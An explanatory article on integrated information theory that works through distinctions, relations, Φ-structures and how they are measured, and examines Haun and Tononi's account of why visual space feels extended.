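# Relations, Φ-structures and the quality of experience in integrated information theory

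## What are distinctions, relations and Φ-structures?

Integrated information theory (IIT) is a theory of consciousness that the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed in 2004. He and his colleagues have revised it several times, and the current version is IIT 4.0. According to the theory, an experience is a structure of causes and effects that a physical system, such as part of a brain, has over itself. Most theories of consciousness start with the brain and ask how it could produce experience, but Tononi starts by listing the properties that every experience must have, then asks what a physical system would have to be like to account for them. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are critical of other parts of the theory, regard this approach as unique among current theories (*Integrated information theory*, 2026).

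*Integrated Information Theory* (Tononi and Boly, 2025) gives the example of a woman who looks down and sees her body, her hand and a book. The hand belongs to the body and lies on the book. IIT uses different parts of its mathematics to answer two questions about this experience. The first is why it exists at all, when there is no experience in dreamless sleep even though the brain stays active. The second is why it feels the way it does, with a book out in space and a hand on top of it, and not like a smell or a tune. Much confusion about the theory comes from conflating the two questions.

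Both parts rest on IIT's axioms, which state that experience exists and has five further properties. An experience exists for the one who has it (intrinsicality). It is this particular experience (information). It is one whole rather than a left half plus a right half (integration). It has definite borders; the visual field, for example, does not extend behind the head (exclusion). It has a structure, made of distinctions and the relations that bind them (composition). In the example, the hand and the book are distinctions, and the hand's lying on the book is a relation. Each axiom has a matching "postulate", which states what a physical system must be like to support an experience. The first four postulates are used to find the physical basis of an experience, and composition is used to explain how the experience feels. Tononi and Boly consider all the axioms irrefutable. Barrett and colleagues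 call exclusion a reasonable assumption, but one that introspection does not make obvious.

### Units, cuts and complexes

IIT's physical description starts with units, which are parts of a system that someone can observe and manipulate and that have at least two states, such as neurons or logic gates. A set of interacting units is a substrate. The only information IIT uses about a substrate is a table of probabilities, which lists how likely each next state is after the units are put into each of their possible joint states. Mass, charge and chemistry matter only through their effect on that table.

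Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, work through a network of three units, A, B and C, that can each be ON or OFF. The network's current state is aBC, where a capital letter means ON and a small letter means OFF. Each unit tends to switch ON or OFF according to the weighted sum of its inputs, with some noise. The three units have eight joint states, so the table has eight rows and eight columns.

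Consider just the pair aB, with C as background. IIT requires that the pair have causal power over itself in both directions. Its current state must make some next state of the pair more likely than chance would, and some previous state of the pair must make the current state more likely than chance would. The measure of this power is intrinsic information. On the effect side it is

$$ii_e(s, s') = p(s' \mid s)\,\log_2 \frac{p(s' \mid s)}{p(s')}$$

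where $s$ is the current state, $s'$ is a possible next state, and $p(s')$ is the probability of $s'$ averaged over all current states, with equal weight for each. The logarithm shows how far the current state raises the probability of $s'$ above chance. The factor in front of it lowers the score when the system might equally well go somewhere else. The unit of measurement is the ibit, for "intrinsic bit".

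*System Integrated Information* (Marshall, Grasso and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how sharply the front factor lowers intrinsic information when a system is noisy. Four noiseless units, each with its own input–output rule, lead with certainty to one of sixteen possible states, so their intrinsic information is 1 × log₂ 16 = 4 ibits. If one of the four units goes to its expected state only 60% of the time, the intrinsic information drops by about half, to 1.95 ibits.

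The state with the highest intrinsic information is the system's effect, and a parallel calculation identifies its cause. For the pair aB, cause and effect are both Ab, the reverse of the current state. In IIT, units "specify" a cause or an effect only in the sense that their present state by itself points to it, given the table. The pair need not have been in state Ab a moment ago or enter it next, since outside influences may push it elsewhere.

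A set of units could have causal power over itself only because each of its parts does on its own. IIT therefore cuts the set to test whether it is irreducible. The cut replaces the signals between parts with random noise, in one direction or both. IIT then applies the formula above again, with the probability after the cut in place of the chance probability. If the cut makes no difference, the result is zero.

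A set of units can be cut in many ways, and the theory uses the cut that does the least damage relative to the number of connections it could sever. Without that correction for size, the search would often just separate a single unit and miss the set's real weak points. The system integrated information, φ_s, is the damage this cut does on the cause side or the effect side, whichever is smaller. Any set in which signals run only from inputs to outputs, with no path back, has a φ_s of zero.

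In the three-unit network, the pair aB has a φ_s of 0.17 ibits, unit a alone has 0.04, and the full set aBC has 0.13. These sets overlap, and under the exclusion postulate only the one with the highest φ_s is a complex, which IIT takes to be the substrate of one experience. Here the complex is aB, so C is excluded, although all three units together are nearly as integrated as the pair. The same rule determines the size of the units and the length of the time steps. In a brain, the relevant units might be neurons, groups of neurons or something smaller, depending on which gives the highest φ_s.

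### From the complex to its structure

The analysis so far identifies a set of units and assigns it a number, but it doesn't describe how an experience feels. To describe that, IIT unfolds the complex, which means applying the same kind of test to every non-empty subset of its units. A complex of n units has 2ⁿ − 1 of these subsets, so the pair has three: a, B and aB.

A subset in its current state is a mechanism. Each mechanism has two purviews, which are the sets of units within the complex over which its cause and its effect are most irreducible. The purviews can differ from each other, and neither has to include the mechanism's own units. A mechanism together with its irreducible cause and effect is a distinction, and the distinction's strength, φ_d, is the smaller of the two irreducibility values. A distinction is included only if its cause and effect agree with those of the complex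 as a whole, here Ab.

All three subsets of aB have an irreducible cause and effect. Unit a has its own cause and effect even though it is OFF, because being OFF is a state with consequences like any other. The pair has a cause and effect beyond those of its two units, so a list of what each unit does would be incomplete.

Albantakis and colleagues use a row of three units, a, b and c, to show why the subsets matter. Suppose a system has a mechanism whose effect covers all three together, but none whose effect covers just one of them. Then b is not a separate thing in the system's causal power over itself, even if an outside observer can plainly see it. If the system also has effects over each single unit, the units are separate for the system but have no order. If it also has effects over ab and over bc, but not over ac, the three form a sequence with b in the middle, and this order exists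 only in the way the effects overlap.

Such overlaps are relations. In the small complex, the distinctions of a and aB each have a cause and an effect that include unit B in the state OFF, so a relation binds them. If one included B as ON and the other as OFF, there would be no relation on that unit. A relation's strength, φ_r, depends on how much the distinctions share and on which of them contributes least. Each combination of overlapping causes and effects is a face of the relation. This relation has nine faces because each of the two distinctions can take part through its cause, its effect or both.

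All the distinctions and relations of a complex in its current state make up its Φ-structure. Barrett and colleagues caution against confusing this structure with the physical wiring. The wiring is a set of connections between units, whereas the Φ-structure also includes the causes and effects of whole groups of units, and the overlaps among those causes and effects. A part of a Φ-structure is called a Φ-fold.

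According to a note in the preprint of IIT 4.0, *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), anything that a person can single out by introspection, even a mere spot, corresponds to a Φ-fold, a whole bundle of causal distinctions and relations. The note's explanation is that attention can only highlight groups of units, and so brings up everything that those units specify at once. The hand and the book would then each correspond to a Φ-fold rather than to a single causal distinction. *Consciousness as Intrinsic Structure* (Grasso, Hendren and Tononi, 2026) does use a hand on a book to illustrate distinctions bound by a relation, but there the terms describe the experience and not yet its physical counterpart. If the note is right, introspection can suggest what kind of structure to look for, but nobody could notice an individual causal distinction.

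IIT's central claim, the explanatory identity, is that an experience is identical to the Φ-structure of a complex in its current state. Every property of the experience, including its unity and the position of the book under the hand, should have a counterpart in that structure, with nothing added.

### Two quantities with similar names

The symbols φ_s and Φ look alike, and readers often take them for the same thing. φ_s comes from cutting a set of units at its weakest point, and it decides which sets are complexes. Φ involves no cut of the whole. It is the sum of φ_d over all distinctions and φ_r over all relations, and IIT equates it with the quantity of experience. (The 2022 preprint has "structured information" for Φ, and the 2023 article has "structure integrated information".)

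Systems that perform the same function can have different Φ-structures. Albantakis and colleagues compare three circuits that each count eight coins, as a tollbooth might, and then give a signal. Each circuit has three two-state units and runs through the same cycle of eight overall states. The circuits differ only in how their units depend on one another.

| Circuit | φ_s (ibits) | Result of unfolding |
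|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | One complex with six distinctions and many relations; Φ = 21.01 |
| Second | 2 | One complex with fewer distinctions and relations; Φ = 3.64 |
| Third | 0 | No complex of three units; it splits into three small ones with low Φ |

The first two circuits are equally hard to cut, as measured by φ_s, but Φ is almost six times as large in one as in the other, so Φ cannot be inferred from φ_s alone.

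It is less clear that a larger Φ means more consciousness in any ordinary sense. Relations can far outnumber distinctions even in tiny systems (one five-unit network in the 2023 article has 23 distinctions and 13,740 relations), so Φ largely measures how densely the distinctions overlap. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that IIT equates Φ with the quantity of consciousness, but they think someone can accept much of the theory without ranking all conscious states on one scale. They suggest using several measures instead. That seems reasonable, because a single sum discards most of what the structure contains, and the structure is supposed to account for how an experience feels.

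### How structure entered the theory

Distinctions and relations were added to IIT later. The theory grew out of the dynamic core hypothesis, which Tononi and Gerald Edelman put forward in 1998. They proposed that conscious experience is both unified and highly varied, and that the brain activity behind it should show a measurable mix of both features. The hypothesis addressed what all experiences share but explained little about why one experience differs from another.

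In 2009 David Balduzzi and Tononi took up that problem in *Qualia: the geometry of integrated information*. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of red. Balduzzi and Tononi treated the quality of an experience as a shape in an abstract space with one axis for every possible state of the system. They already thought of quality as structure, but did not yet describe that structure in terms of distinctions and relations. IIT 2.0, the version of the theory from that period, also included only causes, not effects.

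IIT 3.0 followed in 2014, in a paper by Masafumi Oizumi, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi. It was the first version to state axioms and postulates explicitly. Its "concepts", which together formed a "conceptual structure", were close predecessors of today's distinctions. But it had no explicit relations. The closest it came to capturing how concepts were bound together was a distance measure that reflected whether two concepts had similar causes and effects. According to the comparison of versions in the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, an explicit account of relations had been a main goal since the first version.

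Andrew Haun and Tononi first defined relations in their 2019 paper *Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?*, which was also the first attempt to explain a particular quality of experience with the theory. Without overlaps, there is no obvious way to express that one region of space lies inside another or next to it.

IIT 4.0 made relations part of the core theory and changed how it measures them. Haun and Tononi had assessed a relation by adding noise to the interactions of its distinctions. IIT 4.0 instead uses the existing strength of each distinction, φ_d, weighted by how far the distinction overlaps with the others. It also distinguishes a relation from its faces and requires each distinction to specify one cause state and one effect state.

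IIT 4.0 also introduced the clear separation between φ_s and Φ. In IIT 3.0, the search for a complex drew on the structure of concepts, and Φ counted only the concepts affected by the weakest cut. In IIT 4.0, the complex is first identified using φ_s alone, and Φ is then the sum over everything the complex specifies.

IIT 4.0 itself changed somewhat between the preprint and the published article. Both analyse a five-unit network in the state ABcdE with a φ_s of 1.1 ibits, but the preprint reports 21 distinctions, 4,760 relations and a Φ of 10.79, while the article reports 23 distinctions, 13,740 relations and a Φ of 22.26. When unit E goes from ON to OFF, Φ rises somewhat in the preprint but falls somewhat in the article. Albantakis and colleagues describe IIT as a work in progress and list some choices in the algorithm as open, including how to treat background units and how to resolve ties.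 For now, exact values of Φ are best read as specific to one version of the formalism.

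## How does a relation bind distinctions, and how is it measured?

A relation in IIT consists only of the overlap between the distinctions it binds, so it depends entirely on what those distinctions contain. Grasso and colleagues still defined relations as overlaps in 2026.

### What a distinction contains

In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis and colleagues write a distinction as three items:

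$$d(m) = (m,\; z^*,\; \varphi_d)$$

Here $m$ is the mechanism. The second item, $z^*$, consists of the mechanism's cause $z_c^*$ and effect $z_e^*$. The cause and the effect are each a set of units in particular states, such as "A is ON and B is OFF". The third item is the distinction's strength.

To find a mechanism's effect, researchers try every set of units in the complex as a possible purview. For each purview, they replace the influence of all units outside the mechanism with random noise and pick the purview state with the highest intrinsic information. They then test whether the mechanism has this effect as a whole by comparing different cuts. Each cut either splits the mechanism into parts that act separately or severs all its connections to the purview. A one-unit mechanism has no parts, so only the complete cut is possible. As with whole systems, the cut that makes the least difference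 sets the purview's score. The purview with the highest score is the mechanism's effect. A parallel search finds its cause, and φ_d is the lower of the two scores.

*Why Does Space Feel the Way it Does?* (Haun and Tononi, 2019) gives an example with a row of eight units, a to h, which are all OFF and each connect to themselves and their neighbours. The effect of the mechanism cd scores 0.041 over unit c alone and 0.081 over c and d together, the highest of any purview. Its cause is also over c and d and scores 0.052, so the distinction's strength is 0.052, the lower of the two scores. The paper used an earlier version of the measure, but the search had the same steps.

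IIT 4.0 also requires each distinction to agree with the complex's own cause state $s_c'$ and effect state $s_e'$:

$$z_c^* \subseteq s_c' \quad\text{and}\quad z_e^* \subseteq s_e'$$

In the two-unit complex aB, whose cause and effect states are both Ab, a subset whose effect had B in the state ON would not count as a distinction, however irreducible that effect was. Albantakis and colleagues derive this from the information axiom, according to which every experience is a specific one. A component that specified a different state of the complex would conflict with that axiom.

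This requirement also simplifies relations. All causes must agree with the same overall cause state, so two causes can never include the same unit in different states. The same is true of two effects. A mismatch can arise only between a cause and an effect, on a unit that is ON in the complex's cause state and OFF in its effect state, or the reverse. aB has no such unit.

### Overlaps and their faces

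A set of distinctions forms a relation if at least one unit, in the same state, appears in the cause or effect of every distinction in the set. The number of distinctions is the relation's degree. *Why does time feel the way it does?* (2024), which applies IIT to the experience of time, diagrams two distinctions, abcD and bcDe. They can share a relation of degree two, and each can also have a relation of degree one with itself.

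A relation's degree doesn't show how its distinctions overlap. Two distinctions might share a unit only through their causes, or the cause of one might overlap with the effect of the other. IIT describes these overlaps using the relation's faces. A face consists of the cause, the effect or both from each distinction, provided that they all have at least one unit in common, in the same state. The common units are the face's purview, and the number of causes and effects in the face is its degree.

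In the complex aB, the relation between the distinctions of a and aB has nine faces, all on unit B in the state OFF. The table gives the degree of each.

| | Cause of aB | Effect of aB | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause of a** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Effect of a** | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Both** | 3 | 3 | 4 |

These nine faces belong to a single relation of degree two. If only the two causes included B, the relation would have one face. A relation among n distinctions can have up to 3ⁿ faces. The term "face" comes from geometry, where a triangle or a tetrahedron has faces of several dimensions. Diagrams in IIT papers accordingly draw faces of degree two as lines and faces of higher degree as surfaces.

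The joint purview of a relation consists of all the units that appear in at least one of its face purviews. The preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* proves that we can find it without listing the faces, by merging each distinction's cause and effect into one set and seeing which units, in which states, occur in all the merged sets. This works because if every distinction includes a given unit in its cause or its effect, then some face contains that unit.

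A single distinction can also have a relation, called a self-relation, if its cause and effect share a unit in the same state. A self-relation has one face, made of the cause and the effect. The merging method doesn't work here because, with only one merged set, it would return all the distinction's units, not just those that the cause and effect share. In aB, the distinctions of a and aB each have a self-relation, since the cause and effect of each include B in the state OFF. Haun and Tononi use self-relations in their account of felt space, where every spot overlaps itself.

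### Why a larger mechanism cannot replace a relation

Albantakis and colleagues conclude that only a relation can capture the overlap between the distinctions of a and aB. IIT already tests groups of units as mechanisms, but no larger mechanism in aB could capture this overlap, because the units of a and aB taken together are just a and B. That pair already has its own distinction, which links one cause to one effect but does not show that the distinction of a also includes B in the state OFF.

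The more general reason is that distinctions have no internal structure. In the earlier example of three units in a row, an effect over abc does not by itself make b a separate thing for the system. Expressing even "b is part of abc" in IIT requires another distinction that covers b and a relation that binds the two.

Researchers need the table of probabilities that describes the substrate to test a mechanism, but they can find the relations from the finished list of distinctions alone. Two complexes with the same distinctions therefore always have the same relations. Albantakis and colleagues write that relations "inherit" their existence from the distinctions they bind. Relations thus add structure to a complex's causal power without being further causes and effects in their own right.

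This one-way dependence has an exception when two purviews tie for the same mechanism. Under the rule in the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, researchers choose the purview that gives the complex the higher Φ. This is generally the one with more relations, so relations help determine what the distinction contains.

### How overlaps put units in order

In Albantakis and colleagues' row of three units, the order comes from overlaps, and the relations are few enough to count by hand. The example considers only effects and leaves out causes. The ordered version has six effects: a, b, c, ab, bc and abc. The relations follow from which effects include each unit:

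| Shared unit | Effects that include it |
|---|---|
| a | a, ab, abc |
| b | b, ab, bc, abc |
| c | c, bc, abc |

Three pairs of effects share *a*, six share *b*, and three share *c*. That makes twelve, but the pair (*ab*, *abc*) is counted under both *a* and *b*, and the pair (*bc*, *abc*) under both *b* and *c*. Counting each pair once leaves ten two-way relations.

For the three-way relations, unit a gives one set of effects (a, ab, abc), and unit c gives another (c, bc, abc). Unit b is in four effects, which give four more sets of three. No set appears under more than one unit, so there are six three-way relations. The four effects that include b also form the only four-way relation. There are 17 relations in all, and each has a single face because causes are left out.

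Without the effects ab and bc, only a, b, c and abc remain. The three single-unit effects don't overlap with one another, but each overlaps with abc, which gives three relations.

The larger structure has an order and the smaller one doesn't, and swapping the names of two units shows why. In the smaller structure, swapping any two names leaves the pattern of relations unchanged, so nothing marks one unit as the middle one. In the larger structure, swapping a and c also leaves the pattern unchanged, but swapping a and b changes it, because the effect b takes part in seven relations while the effects a and c take part in only three each. The effects ab and bc overlap only on b, so b lies between a and c. The order has no direction, because the relations are the same whether the row reads a, b, c or c, b, a.

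More relations don't always mean more order. If the system also had an effect over a and c, the total would rise from 17 to 30 (fifteen two-way, twelve three-way and three four-way relations). But then swapping the names of any two units would again leave the structure unchanged, and there would be no middle unit. The order of the units depends on which overlaps exist and which are missing. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to infer the character of an experience from the number of relations, although IIT itself ties quality to the whole structure and uses the sum Φ only for quantity.

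### How strong is a relation?

*Intrinsic meaning, perception, and matching* (2024), a paper that applies IIT to perception, describes a relation's strength as the integrated information lost when one distinction is cut away from the others. The formula in the 2023 article is

$$\varphi_r(\boldsymbol{d}) = \min_{d \,\in\, \boldsymbol{d}} \left( |o| \times \frac{\varphi_d}{|z_c^* \cup z_e^*|} \right)$$

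where $\boldsymbol{d}$ is the set of related distinctions and $|o|$ is the number of units in their joint purview. The fraction divides a distinction's strength equally among all the units in its cause and effect. A unit that appears in the same state in both counts once, but a unit that is ON in one and OFF in the other counts twice. Each distinction's share per unit is then multiplied by the number of shared units, and the lowest result is the strength of the relation. PyPhi, the free software that IIT researchers use for these calculations, has a separate function for the share per unit.

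In this invented example, distinction X has a strength of 0.6 ibits. Its cause is over units a and b and its effect is over b and c, so it covers three units. Distinction Y has a strength of 0.3 ibits, and its cause and effect are over the same two units. All units are OFF. In one version, Y covers c and d, so it shares one unit with X. In the other, Y covers b and c, so it shares two.

| | X | Y | φ_r |
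|---|---|---|---|
| Strength (φ_d) | 0.6 | 0.3 | |
| Units covered | 3 | 2 | |
| Share per unit | 0.20 | 0.15 | |
| One shared unit | 0.20 | 0.15 | **0.15** |
| Two shared units | 0.40 | 0.30 | **0.30** |

The relation has three faces when X and Y share one unit and nine when they share two. But its strength only doubles, because the formula uses the number of units in the joint purview, regardless of how many faces contain them.

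A relation can't be stronger than its weakest distinction. The joint purview consists of units that every distinction includes, so it can't be larger than the set of units any one of them covers. Each distinction therefore contributes at most its full φ_d, and the formula takes the smallest contribution. With two shared units, the relation between X and Y reaches this limit because both of Y's units are shared and Y contributes all of its 0.3. Full overlap of the weaker distinction can therefore be enough to reach the maximum, although Albantakis and colleagues describe the maximum as the case in which all the distinctions overlap fully.

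*Upper bounds for integrated information* (2023) concludes from this limit that making a relation as strong as possible requires raising the strength of its weakest distinction. The formula also implies that adding another distinction to a relation between two or more can never make it stronger, because the joint purview cannot grow and the minimum cannot rise. Relations of high degree tend to be weak, but there can be very many of them.

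### Adding up Φ

Written as a formula, the sum Φ is

$$\Phi = \sum \varphi_d + \sum \varphi_r$$

If X and Y were the only distinctions of a complex and shared one unit, the distinctions would contribute 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 ibits, and the relation between them would contribute 0.15. Each distinction also has a self-relation, which contributes 0.20 for X, whose cause and effect share only unit b, and 0.30 for Y, whose cause and effect share both units. Φ would then be 0.9 + 0.15 + 0.20 + 0.30 = 1.55 ibits.

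Y's strength contributes to this sum through the distinction itself, its self-relation, and its relation with X. A distinction whose cause and effect are identical always adds at least twice its φ_d to Φ. In larger structures, this repetition grows quickly. Ten distinctions that all include the same unit in the same state form 1,013 relations of degree two or higher, and twenty form 1,048,555. Researchers can calculate the number of relations and their total strength without listing each relation.

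The relations also determine which parts of a Φ-structure belong together. Albantakis and colleagues call a distinction with all its relations a distinction Φ-fold, and those relations are the distinction's context. A "content" Φ-fold is a group of distinctions with heavy overlap and many relations among them, regardless of which units specify them or how close together their mechanisms are in the substrate. It is IIT's proposed counterpart for one content of an experience.

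### What changed between 2019 and 2023

When Haun and Tononi introduced relations, they measured them by cutting connections again. In the row of eight units, the effect of the mechanism bcd covers b, c and d, and that of cde covers c, d and e. The two effects share c and d, both of which are OFF. Haun and Tononi considered three possible overlaps: c alone, d alone, and both. For each, they found the weakest cut, put noise on the connections it severed, and measured how much each effect lost. For the overlap over both units, the weakest cut stops bcd from constraining d and cde from constraining c. They added the two losses for each overlap and chose the overlap with the highest total, which was c and d together.

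| | 2019 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as one relation | Each overlapping combination of causes and effects | Each set of overlapping distinctions; the combinations are its faces |
| Which units the relation covers | The overlap with the highest score | All shared units |
| What each distinction contributes | The loss after a new cut | Its existing φ_d, in proportion to the units shared |
| How the contributions combine | Sum | Minimum |
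| Number of distinctions | "Order" | Degree of the relation |
| Number of causes and effects | "Degree" | Degree of the face |

The nine faces of the relation in aB would have counted as up to nine separate relations in the 2019 paper. Relation counts from that paper are therefore not comparable with those from IIT 4.0, and "degree" means something different in each.

The appendix of the preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* gives a reason for dropping the second round of cuts. Each distinction has already been shown to be irreducible, and relations are built from finished distinctions, so a distinction's full strength should count toward a relation, weighted by how much of it overlaps. This is a reasonable argument for leaving the distinctions intact, but the new method discards information. The old cuts could detect how strongly a distinction was tied to the particular units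 it shared, whereas the new formula accounts for shared units only by their number.

The preprint and the article define relations and their strength in the same way but report different numbers of relations for the same five-unit network, presumably because their distinctions differ.

### Which steps have an argument behind them

Albantakis and colleagues tie several parts of the definition to IIT's postulates. Related distinctions must include a unit in the same state because a relation, like the experience, has to be specific. A relation covers all the shared units because leaving any out would lower its strength, and under IIT the rival candidate with the most causal power is the one that exists. They justify taking the minimum by the principle of minimal existence, which states that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". The same principle is the basis for finding the weakest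 cut of a system and for taking the smaller of a distinction's cause and effect scores. The formula for φ_r is therefore consistent with the rest of the theory, though Albantakis and colleagues present these principles as good explanations and don't derive them from the axioms.

Dividing φ_d equally among the units, by contrast, is an assumption, and the 2023 article gives no argument that the units contribute equally. Suppose that X's strength came mostly from unit a, and that unit c accounted for only 0.05 of the 0.6 ibits. With an unequal division, the relation between X and Y on unit c would have a strength of 0.05 ibits instead of 0.15. But a better rule isn't obvious, because intrinsic information doesn't simply add up across units when outcomes are uncertain, so a distinction's strength has no natural breakdown into amounts per unit.

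The article's reason for making φ_r depend on the number of shared units is that distinctions are related by including common units in common states. This supports treating more overlap as a stronger relation, but not treating twice the overlap as exactly twice the strength. Adding distinctions and relations into one total, with a weight of one for each, is a further choice. Someone who thinks relations merely describe how distinctions overlap could reasonably give them less weight, or leave them out of the quantity of experience altogether.

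None of these choices affects which relations exist. Every distinction has a φ_d above zero, so any set of distinctions that share a unit in the same state has a φ_r above zero. The irreducibility requirement for relations therefore never rules out an overlap, whereas many candidate distinctions fail the corresponding test. The order of a, b and c would be the same under any rule for dividing φ_d that gave each unit some share, but the strengths of the relations would change, and so would Φ.

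## How does IIT explain why space feels extended?

IIT attributes the spread-out feel of a visual scene to overlaps like those that put three units in order. Haun and Tononi treat this extendedness as a quality of experience in its own right, which needs explaining as much as the blue of the sky does. Grasso and colleagues suggest that without it, colours would have no field to lie in and would all sit on top of one another, much as odours do.

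Haun and Tononi started with space for two reasons. Through introspection, anyone can pick out regions of a scene and notice how they fit together, whereas a colour seems to have no parts to find. Parts of the cortex are also wired like grids, which gave them a plausible substrate to study. Their attempt assumes that science can explain subjective properties as well as behaviour and brain activity, a view that Ellia, Hendren and colleagues (2021) defend in *Consciousness and the fallacy of misplaced objectivity*.

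### Spots and how they fit together

Someone looking at the night sky can single out a region anywhere in it, as small as one star or as large as the whole sky. Haun and Tononi call any such region a spot. A spot can be dark. The place where a star appears already had a size and neighbours before the star appeared, and it remains after the star fades. Haun and Tononi infer that all the spots are part of the experience, even when the viewer isn't attending to them or is looking at a blank screen.

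They describe four properties of spots, and Grasso and colleagues explain what an experience would lack without them. The last column gives each property's causal counterpart.

| Property | In experience | Without it | In the Φ-structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | Each spot overlaps itself | No steady sense of "here" and "there" | A distinction has its cause and effect over the same units |
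| Inclusion | A spot contains smaller spots and lies inside larger ones | A spot with nothing inside it would feel like a point; one with nothing around it would feel like the whole field | One distinction covers all the units of another |
| Connection | A spot partly overlaps other spots, and the shared part is also a spot | Neighbouring spots would feel unrelated, at no definite distance | Two distinctions partly overlap, and another covers just the shared units |
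| Fusion | Two partly overlapping spots together form a further spot | Space would feel fragmented | Another distinction covers the units of both and nothing more |

There are exceptions at the extremes. The whole field does not lie inside a larger spot, and the smallest points contain no smaller ones.

Grasso and colleagues give reflexivity more content than the trivial fact that everything overlaps itself. They contrast a spot, which stays where it is, with a moment in time, which seems to slip away from itself. The causal counterpart of reflexivity is also a restriction, because a mechanism's cause and effect purviews can differ. Connection and fusion require more than overlap too. For example, two distinctions might share units d and e in a system that has no distinction over d and e alone. The shared part would then not be a spot for that system.

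### A row of eight units

The next step was to find a network with these properties. Haun and Tononi computed the row of eight units, a to h, from which the earlier example of the mechanism cd came. Each unit has a connection of strength 1 to itself and ¼ to each neighbour. Its probability of being ON at the next step is

$$p(\text{ON}) = \frac{x^5}{0.25 + x^5}$$

where $x$ is the total strength of the connections it receives from units that are ON. If both its neighbours are OFF, a unit that is ON stays ON 80% of the time, and a unit that is OFF never switches ON. If both neighbours are ON, a unit that is OFF switches ON about 11% of the time. The row therefore tends to stay as it is, with a little influence passing between neighbours. Haun and Tononi chose these settings because they gave a structure that was easy to describe, and they report that other settings gave qualitatively similar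 results.

With all the units OFF, 133 of the 255 possible mechanisms specify distinctions. The mechanism cde shows how the four properties arise. Its cause and its effect are both over c, d and e, so its distinction is reflexive. It includes the distinction de, and cdef includes it. It is connected to def because the two partly overlap and the units they share, d and e, have a distinction of their own. The distinction cdef is the fusion of cde and def, which together cover exactly its units. Likewise, cde is the fusion of cd and de.

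The cause and effect cover the same units in 115 of the 133 distinctions and differ by one or two units in the rest. Haun and Tononi count 81 distinctions as extending both up to larger distinctions and down to smaller ones, and 36 as extending in only one direction. The remaining 16 cover single units and do not extend. Several distinctions can pick out the same spot, so the number of distinctions does not equal the number of spots. The mechanisms bde and cdf, for example, also have their causes and effects over c, d and e, so at least three distinctions pick out that stretch of the row.

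For comparison, Haun and Tononi scrambled the row's connections, keeping the same number but letting some become negative. The scrambled network had more distinctions (153), but none of them was extended, and 18 did not overlap themselves. Having many distinctions is therefore not enough to make a structure spatial. The comparison would be cleaner if they had changed only the arrangement of the connections and not their signs, though they mention similar results for other random networks.

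They left out the calculation of whether the row is a complex, so their result describes the structure a grid would contribute if it were part of the substrate of an experience.

### Region, location, size, boundary and distance

Haun and Tononi derive the more familiar properties of space from these same relations. The definitions are easier to follow in an idealised row, where every unbroken run of the eight units has exactly one distinction and no other set of units has any. This gives 36 distinctions.

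| Property of a spot | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Region | The spots it includes | For cde: c, d, e, cd and de |
| Size | The number of spots in its region | For cde: 5 |
| Location | The spots that include it | For cde: 11 spots, from bcde and cdef up to the whole row |
| Boundary | The smallest spots connected to it | For cde: bc and ef |
| Distance from another spot | The smallest spot that includes both, with its region | For bc and fg: bcdefg |

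The larger spots that include a spot give its location, much as a postal address places a house in a street, a town and a country. The spots abc and cde have the same size, but different larger spots include them, so they are in different places. A spot at the end of the row has a boundary on only one side, which for abcd is de. The whole row has no boundary, and this matches the visual field, which does not seem to end at a line with more space beyond it.

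The definition of distance fits ordinary use less well. The spots cd and ef touch, and so do abcd and efgh. But the smallest spot that includes cd and ef is cdef, which has nine spots in its region, while the smallest that includes abcd and efgh is the whole row, which has 35. By this definition, the larger spots are much further apart. The measure is more like the distance between the far edges of two spots than the gap between them, so it is closest to the ordinary meaning of distance when the spots are very small.

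Like the row of three units, the structure has no direction, so it does not distinguish left from right. The locations of abc and fgh, for example, are mirror images. Haun and Tononi do not explain why space feels as if it has a centre, though they suggest that links to grids for the body might supply one. Distinguishing left from right may require something similar.

### From a row to a surface

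The visual field has at least two dimensions, and unfolding a two-dimensional grid takes far more computation than unfolding a row, so Haun and Tononi examined only part of one. They built a hexagonal grid in which each unit connects to itself and to six neighbours, set every unit to OFF, and examined a few distinctions in one corner. Each distinction had its cause and effect over similar patches of units, and the distinctions satisfied inclusion, connection and fusion in the same way as in the row. Haun and Tononi argue that the rest of the grid would follow the same pattern, because the pattern depends on connections between near neighbours. Their argument is plausible, but it extrapolates from a few distinctions to the whole grid.

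They also propose a way to work out the number of dimensions from the relations alone. They adapt it from topology, the branch of mathematics that studies properties such as connectedness and dimension. Short overlapping pieces can cover a line so that no point lies in more than two of them. When small overlapping pieces cover a surface, some points must lie in at least three. Subtracting one from these minimum overlaps gives the number of dimensions, which is one for a line and two for a surface.

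An idealised row has one dimension by this measure. The row that Haun and Tononi computed strictly has two, because some of its distinctions cover pairs of units with a gap between them, such as b and d. They compare its shape to a long, flat ribbon and expect a real hexagonal grid to have three dimensions, like a sheet with some thickness. This is awkward for IIT, which requires every feature of the structure to have a counterpart in experience, because nothing in the experience of a blank screen obviously corresponds to the thickness. Haun and Tononi do not offer this thickness as an account of felt depth, which they leave for later work.

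### Dark skies and bright stars

All the units in these examples are OFF, and in a brain they would correspond to nearly silent neurons. IIT still assigns an extended structure to the grid because, as in the complex aB, being OFF has consequences. If unit d had been ON, it would probably have stayed ON and made its neighbours slightly more likely to switch ON. When c and d are both OFF, the probability that both will be OFF at the next step is 99.6%, even when random noise replaces the other units.

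A disabled neuron is also silent, but it would be silent whatever input it received, so its silence carries no information about the past and has no alternative that would have changed the future. Haun and Tononi therefore distinguish inactive neurons from inactivated, or disabled, ones. They predict that a dark sky will feel extended as long as the grid works, and that disabling only the connections between neighbours would end the experience of space even if the neurons kept firing. In one passage, Grasso and colleagues reverse a related prediction, saying that silencing working neurons would alter felt space and disabling them would leave it unchanged. This conflicts with Haun and Tononi's 2019 reasoning and looks like a slip.

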